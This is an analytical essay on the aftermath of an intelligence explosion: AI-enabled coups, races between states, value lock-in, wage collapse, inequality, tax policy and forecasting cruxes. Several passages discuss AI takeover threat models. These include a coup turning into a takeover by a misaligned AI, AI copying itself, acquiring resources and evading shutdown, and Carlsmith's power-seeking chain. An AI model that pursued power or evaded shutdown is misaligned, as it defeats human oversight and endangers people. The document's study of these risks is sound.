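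Better alignment would not prevent a coup and could make one easier, since plotters want systems that do exactly as they are told. The robots in a modern army might be thousands of copies of a single model, so they would probably all obey or all refuse. Whether they took part in a coup would then depend on how a few engineers had trained that model, rather than on the consciences of many officers.

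Engineers could train an AI system to refuse illegal orders. This seems worth doing, but a system that decides for itself when to disobey is harder to correct if it has the wrong goals. People plotting a coup with AI have to give the system the means to overpower everyone else, and if they have misjudged its goals, their coup could turn into a takeover by AI.

The most obvious obstacle to a coup is that several developers are likely to have comparable systems. A company can't easily seize a country if three competitors can detect the attempt and help the government resist. Competitors offer much less protection against the government itself, which can give all of them orders. Open models, which anyone can download and run, would give a ruler's opponents some of the abilities the ruler has. But opponents running 1,000 copies at home would still be far weaker than an army running a million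 in its data centres. Open models could also help people build weapons.

This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse want AI infrastructure spread across democratic countries and access to the leading systems kept open to many parties. Observers could fairly easily tell how well such measures were working by checking how long developers use their best systems privately before others get anything comparable, whether independent inspectors can search military systems for hidden loyalties, and whether those systems follow the law when a commander tells them not to.

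### Races between states

A country could also gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. Software leads can widen quickly during an intelligence explosion, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a country with better software would still face a nuclear-armed rival.

Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a perfect missile defence possible. A defence that stops 99% of incoming warheads would still let through about two out of 200. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 200, it would need about a 99.95% chance of stopping each one, and nobody could test it under real conditions beforehand. A first strike that destroyed most of the warheads on the ground would leave fewer to intercept, but the attacker would have to find them first.

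The political scientist James Fearon argues that these schemes could fail against countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think that spies would soon copy any advantage. These are good reasons to doubt that a lead in software would quickly lead to military victory, but they are less convincing over a decade. If Binder is right about robot factories, a country that built them while its rival did not could become overwhelmingly richer without fighting, and nuclear weapons are poorly suited to preventing that.

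The prospect of such a lead may be dangerous even if nobody achieves it. States have started wars because they feared that a rival was about to become much stronger. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI: politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely risky. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a source of tension.

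Speed would make a crisis of this kind harder to manage. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, if the events of the last century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI advisers might help, but a president would also have to decide within those 20 minutes how far to trust them.

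Racing also makes takeover by misaligned AI more likely because it leaves less time for safety work. If a new system is unsafe, and each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it, the chance that at least one releases it is 19% with two developers and 65% with ten. Having more rival developers therefore makes a coup or a monopoly harder but a careless release more likely, so a policy that reduces one danger may increase the other.

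Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of misalignment is a reason for the United States to race, because a country twelve months ahead could spend six of them on safety and still be first. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack in the meantime and that the American government would want to use its lead for safety. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. The plan also requires the leader to know how far ahead it is. AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, and a government that isn't sure of its lead will be reluctant to slow down for safety.

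It isn't clear that such a race has begun. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. Much greater secrecy in either country would suggest that a race had begun. The time each country takes to match the other's best systems would show whether a lasting lead was possible, though the most important systems might be secret by then.

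### Why the result might last

Societies have changed in the past because rulers died and their successors wanted different things, officials bent the rules, citizens rebelled, foreigners invaded, and inventions disrupted existing plans. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove most of these sources of change. Society might then reach lock-in, in which its institutions or values become very hard to change for a very long time.

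The fullest version of this argument comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, as Forethought summarises it. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever. It could proceed as follows:

1. Train an AI system to understand the constitution and have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give the system authority over military and police AI, and the power to stop anyone from building AI that is disloyal to the constitution.
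3. Store copies of the system in several places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Restart the original from time to time, and have it check that the systems now in charge still have the same goals.

The last step would be like asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by a clause of the US Constitution, instead of leaving judges to guess. Two governments could use the same method to enforce a treaty if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do.

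A government might not need much enforcement to stay in power. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and a population designed to approve of its rulers wouldn't rebel. A democracy could do something similar with good intentions, by making sure that each new generation shared the moral views of the present one. If people in 1700 had been able to do this, their views on slavery might still prevail.

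Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. The feature can keep changing afterwards, as long as far fewer outcomes remain likely. This helps explain why early accidents could matter so much.

A game with an urn shows the effect. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but before the first draw it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the first ball is red, the expected final share rises from a half to two-thirds. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, another draw hardly changes the share. Many people think of history as if the player put back only the drawn ball, so that no draw had a lasting effect.

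The chance events early in an intelligence explosion that affect its outcome might include which country is ahead, who sits on a company's board that month, and how somebody words a treaty. MacAskill thinks that whether the United States or China came to dominate could affect the far future, even if the winner's system of government later changed a great deal. Nobody can forecast these events today, but someone who knew how they had turned out might forecast some features of the next thousand years better than anyone can now forecast the next thirty.

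Hanson had replied to an earlier version of this argument, which MacAskill made in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that immortal agents don't necessarily have stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last forever in principle, but in practice it decays and people keep altering it. Immortality doesn't stop competition either. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. Hanson concluded that lock-in by conquest requires one power to take over everywhere. He thought this would need an extremely fast takeoff, which he doubts will happen.

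The argument from drift seems weaker than the argument from competition. No nation has ever been able to compare its officials with exact copies of its founders, so the past drift of nations is limited evidence about institutions that could make that comparison. The copies would be less useful for entirely new questions. A system trained to enforce a constitution that never mentions digital minds would have to decide whether they can vote, and two faithful copies might give different answers depending on how the question was worded.

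Competition is a more serious obstacle to lock-in, and MacAskill largely accepts this. He thinks a lasting order would need either a dominant power or defences strong enough to preserve a balance between several powers. The likelihood of lock-in therefore depends on whether anyone gains a decisive advantage and whether new weapons favour attackers or defenders.

A regime could matter a great deal without lasting forever. If it has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has an even chance of surviving for 69 years. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.01%, it would have an even chance of surviving for about 6,900 years, longer than recorded history. Hanson also notes that any power on Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, but that would not help the people living under it before then.

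MacAskill's 2022 book proposed a long period of reflection, during which humanity would debate its values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson's most troubling objection, made on Overcoming Bias, is that any central power strong enough to bring this period about, and to limit competition between nations during it, could itself produce the lock-in that MacAskill wanted to avoid.

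## How the gains are distributed

Even if nobody seizes power, most people could end up poorer in a much richer world. For example, a country might have 100 people who each earn $50,000 a year. Machines then take over most of the work, one person owns the machines, and the country's income rises tenfold. If the other 99 people now earn $25,000 each, half of what they earned before, the owner gets about $47.5 million and the average income is $500,000.

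Published research on AI leans towards predicting higher incomes and greater inequality. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 768 studies of AI and well-being. The expected effects were mainly good in 55% of the studies of income and mainly bad in 57% of the studies of inequality. More than half of the 768 studies were conceptual, so the review is better evidence of what researchers find plausible than of what will happen.

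### What sets wages when machines can do the job

No employer will pay a person much more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. If the computing power needed to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work rents for $4, the bookkeeper can charge about $4 an hour. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because a person who does the books frees that computing power for other uses.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) builds a model of the whole economy on this idea. He assumes that machines with enough computing power could do any job, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. Some work, such as producing food or energy, is a bottleneck because the economy can't keep growing without more of it. In the model, firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. People may keep other work, such as live performance, but only where a machine would cost more than they do. More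 computing power then raises output but not the limit on wages, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and a single human brain between 10^16 and 10^18. By those estimates, eight billion people still have between 80,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as the machines. If the machines' total doubled every year, it would match the human total in 16 to 23 years. Under full automation, labour's share of income could then be at most half, and seven years later it would be below 1%. This could happen much sooner if AI systems need fewer operations than a brain does for the same work.

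People may also pay for some services because a human provides them. Restrepo doubts that this would protect many jobs, and asks whether parents would deny a sick child a superhuman diagnosis because it lacked "the human touch". He is probably right about medicine, but the argument is less convincing for priests or footballers. Even a modest preference for human work could raise total wages. If the economy grew 100-fold and people spent 5% of their income on human services, the labour share would fall from about 60% to 5%, but total wages would be about eight times their earlier level.

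### Why the models disagree

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. As AI improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks. If human tasks have no maximum complexity, some are always left for people, and wages may rise forever. If there is a maximum, which is plausible because brains are finite, wages collapse by the time machines reach it.

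Wages can also collapse earlier. Automation at first makes workers more valuable, because machines do the rest of the job and people are scarce, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. Korinek and Suh's formula gives the figures below for an economy in which machines can do ten times as much work as people, the number of machines is fixed, and tasks are strong complements (an elasticity of 0.2).

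| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise more than sixfold, then fall by 85% while machines learn to do another 8% of tasks. A forecaster who extrapolated from past wages would make accurate predictions until just before the fall.

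In practice people would keep building machines, which makes the remaining human work more valuable, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With the values in Korinek and Suh's main simulations, if the complexity of tasks has no limit, wages eventually grow by 2% a year when machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages grow by 18% a year when machines take over 9% of those tasks annually, but by 6% when they take over 15%. If machines take over more than 18% annually, wages collapse even though there are always tasks that only people can do.

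When full automation takes 20 years in these simulations, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, but start growing again around the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make labour scarce. An economist studying that economy in year five might wrongly conclude that human labour had permanently lost its value.

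Restrepo, by contrast, finds that total wages can't end up below their level before AI arrived, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Restrepo compares the final economy with one that has no computing power, and wages in the table also finish exactly where they were before there were any machines. Today's workers are between these two points. They already use a great deal of equipment and land that mostly belongs to others, and a zone without AI would have to outbid AI companies for it.

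Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if other resources are scarce, though he thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic. If a fixed resource such as minerals takes 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in their slow-automation scenario, because the resource limits how many machines are worth building.

### Who owns the machines

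*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that labour income is spread widely because each person has one brain and cannot accumulate more, while ownership of capital is highly concentrated and ownership of AI even more so. As labour's share of income falls, people's incomes depend more on what they own.

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect extreme inequality unless governments prevent it. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because machines needed workers, so returns fell and wages rose as the rich accumulated capital. Robots that need no workers would remove this check on inequality.

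The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property such as houses, which doesn't help build robots. Trammell and Patel suggest that if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

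Wealth inequality would keep rising if the rich earned higher returns, as they often do now, partly because they can invest in companies before the public can. Suppose one investor has $1 million that earns 15% a year, another has $10 million that earns 20%, and both reinvest everything. After twenty years they have about $16 million and $383 million, while someone who started with nothing still has nothing. The poorer investor is 16 times richer than before, but the richer one now has about 23 times as much money, up from 10 times.

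Trammell and Patel concede that AI might narrow the difference in returns by making it easier for small savers to pool their money, but they doubt the difference would disappear. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. New founders also displace old fortunes today, but this would stop if machines started the companies, because the profits would go to the machines' owners.

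Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. The labour share can approach zero while people can still do useful work only if owners want to keep adding machines forever. Suppose savers want a return of 3% and AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, largely because newer hardware is better. A machine must then earn 33% a year to be worth building. If returns ever fall below that, the stock of machines stops growing and workers keep some share of income. Binder's estimate that robot factories could double physical output in about a year implies returns well above 33%, but it doesn't show that returns would stay that high.

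Albrecht's objection is stronger against the claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero than against the claim that inequality will become extreme. Suppose workers keep 20% of income and all earn the same wage, while the other 80% goes to owners of capital and is distributed as unequally as American shareholdings, with a Gini coefficient of 0.9. The Gini coefficient for total income would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, higher than in any country on record.

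### Countries that live by selling labour

For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest. They had many underused workers, and imported equipment made those workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to end when machines no longer need workers. Each country's relative income per person would then depend roughly on how much capital per person it started with. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites a 2021 warning by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz that AI might reverse the gains of countries that had developed by offering cheap labour.

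A country might earn $10 billion a year from call centres and office work for foreign clients. If AI can do the same work for $1 billion, the clients switch. The country loses the $10 billion, and if the chips and models are abroad, the $1 billion goes to their owners. Its people can also buy the cheap services, but only if they have an income.

If only one company sold such AI, it could charge $9 billion and keep most of the clients' savings as well. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) describes a model by Athey and Scott Morton (2025) of a country that imports AI from a supplier with such market power. In that model, the supplier's pricing affects how widely firms adopt AI, what displaced workers earn and how well off the country is. Good open models would weaken the supplier's market power, but a poor country would still have to buy the chips to run them.

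Energy might help a few countries, such as the Gulf states, where American firms are building data centres because of the oil. But foreigners own much of the developing world's natural resources, including about half of South Africa's. Even if the poorest countries owned all such resources, they would probably wait a long time before receiving more than the roughly 5% of world income that resources earn now.

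*GAGI* (2026), which proposes an inequality-adjusted measure of GDP, cites an International Monetary Fund scenario in which the best-prepared economies get most of the productivity gains and inequality between countries rises by one to three points on the 100-point Gini scale over a decade. That outcome is much milder than one in which poor countries stop catching up.

### Ways to share the gains

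Governments in rich countries raise most of their money by taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, find that taxes on consumption may have to replace taxes on work as AI displaces workers. If people spent an average of $200,000 a year each, a 25% consumption tax could fund a $50,000 dividend for everyone. The tax wouldn't discourage saving as long as the rate stayed constant, because people would pay the same rate whenever they spent the money. But someone who reinvests almost everything would pay very little, so ownership, and the power that comes with it, could still become concentrated.

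This tax would also raise too little if AI systems themselves came to use most of the world's resources. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting. Suppose a stock of AI systems worth $1 trillion grows by 20% a year before tax. A 10% tax on the stock at the end of each year collects $120 billion at first and leaves the stock growing by 8% a year. A 5% tax collects only $60 billion at first, but the stock grows by 14% a year, so the tax collects more from the fourteenth year on. The best rate depends on how much people care about the future.

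Trammell and Patel prefer a steeply progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide. In the example of the two investors, a tax that took a quarter of the richer one's returns would hold the gap at tenfold. But owners can shift their capital to another country by making new investments there. If two countries start with equal capital and one raises its tax, the other will have twice as much capital as the first after about a decade if returns are 5%, but within a year if returns are 100%. A tax haven that attracted enough robot factories might soon be too powerful for other countries to punish.

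Albrecht argues that even a worldwide capital tax would hurt workers during the transition. Savers who earn less after tax invest less in machines, which lowers workers' wages. The objection is serious while most people live on wages. Once very few do, a capital tax mainly slows growth, and voters might reasonably accept slower growth in return for a share of the gains.

Other capital taxes do less damage. Inheritance taxes discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do, because roughly half of what people leave to their heirs is money they didn't live long enough to spend. Landowners can't avoid a tax by moving their land abroad, but a tax on land and other natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn.

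Political proposals in 2026 have mostly been about taxing AI itself. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* lists Andrew Yang's tax on computing power, Bill Gates's tax on robots, the economist Simon Johnson's support for a computing tax to slow automation, and Donald Trump's wish for AI firms to "give something back to the public". Michel rejects them all and denies that AI is shifting income from workers to capital. Trump's remark is too vague to assess. For the others, *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) usefully distinguishes AI that people consume from AI that firms use to produce other things. A tax on a chatbot that people use for fun is like any other sales tax, but taxing the computing power that a drug company uses for research would make new drugs more expensive.

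Governments could instead own part of the machines. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. But a public fund would have to reinvest to keep its share of capital. Suppose a fund owns 20% of all capital and pays out everything it earns, while private owners reinvest and their capital grows by 15% a year. After twenty years the fund would own 1.5%. A larger fund would also put more of the economy under the control of whoever runs the government, at a time when the government might no longer need its citizens' taxes.

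AI companies could also adopt a windfall clause, a commitment made in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. For example, a company that promised half of its profits above $1 trillion a year would owe $1 trillion if it made $3 trillion. Its directors might sign readily because the company seems unlikely to reach the threshold. But the company might avoid paying by reinvesting its profits, and if it did reach the threshold, it might be too powerful for a court to make it pay.

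### Whether sharing must be arranged beforehand

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. One reason is that nobody yet knows who will win. Ten companies that each have a 10% chance of making a fortune might agree to divide it, since each would otherwise have a 90% chance of getting nothing. Once one of them had won, it would no longer have that reason to share. Timing also matters for windfall clauses, treaties between countries, and public stakes, which are much cheaper to buy before share prices reflect the expected gains.

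Taxes could in principle come later. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to reward hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. But the law professor Daniel Hemel describes a problem with waiting in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (2024). A standard theorem puts the best capital tax at zero before anybody has saved anything, but once people have saved, a tax on what they already own can't discourage that saving. A government therefore has reason to promise low taxes now and break the promise later, and investors who expect this may invest less or move abroad.

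Evidence from Denmark and Sweden gives some support for acting early. They have among the most robots per factory worker in the world but the lowest income inequality in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *GAGI* attributes this to policies that were already in place, including spending on helping people find work. Denmark spends 2.05% of GDP on this, compared with an OECD average of 0.51%. This is encouraging if automation is partial, but helping people find jobs is of little use if machines do nearly all the work.

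### Signs of the direction

Average wages give little early warning of a collapse, since they can rise until shortly before it. Comparing wages in particular occupations with the cost of AI that does the same work would be more informative. If translators' pay fell along with the price of computing power, for instance, the limit that Restrepo describes would already apply to them. If their pay didn't fall even as AI translation became almost free, customers would probably be paying for something that machines couldn't supply.

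How workers fare also depends on why firms leave some work to people. If AI could do the work but the chips are too expensive, Restrepo's model predicts a gradual transition in which total wages keep rising. If firms automate each task as soon as a system can do it, he expects sudden losses for some workers and large temporary gains for those whose tasks machines can't yet do.

The labour share can fall while average wages rise, and part of any fall may have nothing to do with machines. In the United States the share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would lower it further but raise average wages. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites a finding that much of the measured rise in the capital share comes from housing and from firms' power to charge more than their costs. If the labour share fell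 quickly even with both of these excluded, while spending on robots and data centres rose sharply, that would be much stronger evidence that machines were replacing labour.

For ownership, the returns of the largest investors matter more than share prices. If they beat ordinary savers' returns by a growing margin, the gap in the two-investor example is starting to open. Between countries, the earliest sign would probably be falling exports of call-centre and office work, since AI can replace this work without robots. Poor countries that export manufactured goods might keep catching up for years after that.

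## Which variables matter most, and how they interact

Speed, control and the distribution of gains can't be ranked separately, because the effect of each depends on the others. For example, a law that gives every citizen a share in the robot factories has value only if a court can enforce it against whoever runs them. If AI systems have taken control, even the best-designed tax or public fund has no effect.

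### An invented example

The table below gives each variable two values. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Income is in multiples of today's, and political freedom is the chance that people can still vote out their rulers. If AI systems take control, people are equally likely to survive on today's income or go extinct, which counts as an income of zero.

| Speed | In control | Gains | Survival | Average income | Median income | Political freedom |
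|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | People | Shared | 100% | 9 | 7 | 80% |
| Slow | People | Concentrated | 100% | 10 | 1 | 40% |
| Fast | People | Shared | 100% | 11 | 9 | 80% |
| Fast | People | Concentrated | 100% | 12 | 1 | 40% |
| Slow or fast | AI systems | Either | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |

Within a row, speed changes only the incomes, and only slightly, but it also affects which row comes true. Suppose people keep control 90% of the time after a slow explosion and 60% after a fast one. A difference like this is plausible because people make worse decisions in a hurry. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy, a negotiator in the Cuban missile crisis, who believed that the Americans would have chosen a different and much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

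The next table shows the average effect of changing one variable, assuming that slow and fast explosions are equally likely, and that shared and concentrated gains are too.

| Change | Survival | Average income | Median income | Political freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People keep control | +50 points | +10 | +4 | +60 points |
| People share the gains | 0 | −0.8 | +5.1 | +30 points |
| The explosion is slow | +15 points | +1.5 | +0.5 | +18 points |

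Distribution ranks last among the variables in its effect on survival, second for political freedom and first for median income. So someone who studies extinction and someone who studies wages could agree on every number in the example and still disagree about which variable matters most.

Speed affects survival only by changing the chance that people keep control. A fast explosion makes people richer if they keep control, but it lowers expected income because they are more likely to lose control. With these numbers, a fast explosion would raise expected income only if people still had at least a 74% chance of keeping control.

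### How to rank the variables

The simplest way to measure how much a variable matters is to change it and hold the others fixed, but the result depends on the starting point. When a slow explosion leaves AI systems in control and the gains concentrated, sharing the gains adds nothing to median income, and restoring human control adds only 0.5. Neither change seems to matter by itself, but making both adds 6.5.

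Another method is to measure how much of the variance in outcomes (the average squared distance from the mean) each variable explains. If control and sharing are each 50% likely after a slow explosion, control explains 40% of the variance in median income, sharing explains 30%, and the interaction between them explains the other 30%.

These percentages depend on how likely each value is. If people have a 90% chance of keeping control, control explains only 12% of the variance and sharing explains 79%. Losing control would be just as bad, but less likely. Ranking variables by variance can therefore put one near the bottom because the disaster it could cause is rare.

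Forecasters can also ask how much learning a variable's value would shift their forecast. In the example, the chance of survival is 87.5% before any variable is known. Learning the speed moves it to 95% or 80%, and learning who has control moves it to 100% or 50%. This method is the easiest to use without a model, since it needs only people's conditional forecasts.

As with any conditional forecast, though, the shift may occur because the event is evidence about the outcome rather than a cause of it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that even helpful AI regulations might make forecasters more worried, because lawmakers might have acted only after AI had become alarming.

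### What would change forecasters' minds

Rosenberg and Karger's study, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, is the most careful attempt to rank questions about AI risk by how much people would learn from the answers. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

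The participants read, argued and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median worried participant spent 31 hours and moved from 25% to 20%, though some in that group attributed their change to news about AI policy. Each side could summarise the other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

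They also looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. From about 250 ideas, the researchers chose a few dozen and asked for two forecasts on each: the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. Suppose a forecaster's current probability of catastrophe is p, the chance of a yes is c, and the forecast would become p₁ after a yes and p₀ after a no. The question's score is

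c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

where D measures how far the forecast has moved:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Using logarithms makes a move from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would on an ordinary scale. In one example from the study, a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if it did and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10, the question scores 0.0045, about 2% of the 0.217 she would get from learning whether the catastrophe happens.

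For both the sceptics and the worried participants, the highest-scoring question with an answer by 2030 was whether people they trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried (1.2% of the maximum for the median sceptic), and the worried participants from well-known alignment researchers becoming less worried (2.4%). These results are a little disappointing because they show whom each group trusts but not what evidence would persuade those experts.

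The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers would widen the gap by about 10% on average, since the sceptics would hardly react to it.

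Part of this is arithmetic, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever putting it above 1%. But the two sides also disagreed about speed, in the broad sense of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly similar, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

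We can learn little from the scores about the rest of the aftermath, because the only outcome was existential catastrophe. The question of whether American growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 scored zero for the median person on both sides. It might have scored well if the outcome had been median income, as sharing the gains does in the invented example.

The study also didn't measure how the questions interact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that power-seeking AI systems are more likely in a world where AI can write and deploy other AI. Ten questions that each closed 5% of the gap might together close nearly half of it, or hardly more than 5% if their answers all had the same underlying cause.

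The study is now a historical record of what 22 people thought in 2023, just after GPT-4 came out. They gave AI a 10% to 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and they expected such a success to make little difference to their view of the risk. The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in 2026 looks like an example, though that depends on the question's exact wording.

More informative questions may exist. In a related project, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, most of them experts on AI or existential risk, to find such questions. Eight superforecasters' answers implied that the resulting questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The popular questions provide very little information, though, so the new ones may still not provide much. METR's 2025 pilot came closer to addressing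 what follows an acceleration, and its two groups still disagreed about the effects after assuming that an acceleration had happened.

### One contested step in a chain

A long argument can be easier to rank if somebody first splits it into steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does this for the danger that AI systems take control by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, make plans, and understand how power would help those plans.
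2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each step gets a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying these probabilities gives the overall risk. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%. In an invented example where every step is 60% likely, the overall risk is 0.6^6, or 4.7%. Someone who thinks alignment is easier than that, and gives step 3 only 20%, gets 1.6%. Even certainty about step 3 raises the risk only to 7.8%, the highest it can go without changing another step.

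Now suppose step 3 is 10% likely and every other step is 87% likely. The product is again about 5%, but being certain of step 3 would raise it to about 50%. Certainty about a step raises the total most when that step is the least likely one. Two people can therefore agree on the overall risk but disagree widely about how much the difficulty of alignment matters.

New evidence usually affects more than one step. If researchers found that AI systems were hiding their goals during tests, steps 3, 4 and 5 would all become more likely. Small changes also compound. Raising all six steps from 60% to 68% roughly doubles the product, to 9.9%. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% about a year after publishing it, and small revisions to several steps could account for that.

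Nearly the whole chain is about control. Speed matters mainly between steps 4 and 5, where a slower explosion would give people more time to notice the damage and correct it. Distribution isn't in the chain, so a future in which people keep control but most are destitute would count as avoiding this catastrophe.

### Cruxes about the date

Sarma and colleagues list three cruxes in their April 2026 review: whether larger versions of today's AI systems will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence, how quickly such AI would spread through the economy, and how quickly it would then improve. Language models drafted most of the review under the researchers' direction, so it is more useful as a guide to the published debate than as a new judgement.

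The speed of improvement is the only variable in the review that also appears in the list of speed, control and distribution. This is mostly because the review is about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and who controls it afterwards has little bearing on that. Whether today's methods are enough to build it could change the date by decades, but would matter much less to someone who already assumes an intelligence explosion.

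How quickly AI spreads matters for both the date and the aftermath, but Sarma and colleagues think the question may be hard to settle gradually, because slow productivity gains fit both the view that AI will spread slowly and the early years of a technology that later changes everything. Evidence on the other two cruxes should be easier to get. For the first, they suggest testing whether the next generation of very large models can handle problems unlike those in their training. For the speed of improvement, they suggest tracking how much AI research AI systems do, but warn that companies might need more automation just to maintain their present pace.

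### The variable nobody has named

The list of variables may omit an important one. A strategist who was asked in 1935 what would decide the next great war might have named oil, aircraft and industrial capacity. Nobody would have named uranium, because nuclear fission wasn't discovered until the end of 1938. No ranking method could have corrected the omission, because such methods only order the variables already on the list.

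The list of speed, control and distribution has some outside support. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND paper by Chessen and Chowdhury that classifies futures by how centralised ownership is, how large a role governance plays, and how fast AI takes off. But people who have read the same work tend to leave out the same variables, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

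One response is to give a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, uses the example of a die. You know that one side has a star, and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is then between 1/6 and 4/6, and the width of that range shows how much you don't know. Giving a range for what follows an intelligence explosion is more honest than giving a single figure, but it doesn't help much with choosing what to do, because an unnamed variable could widen the range for almost any outcome.

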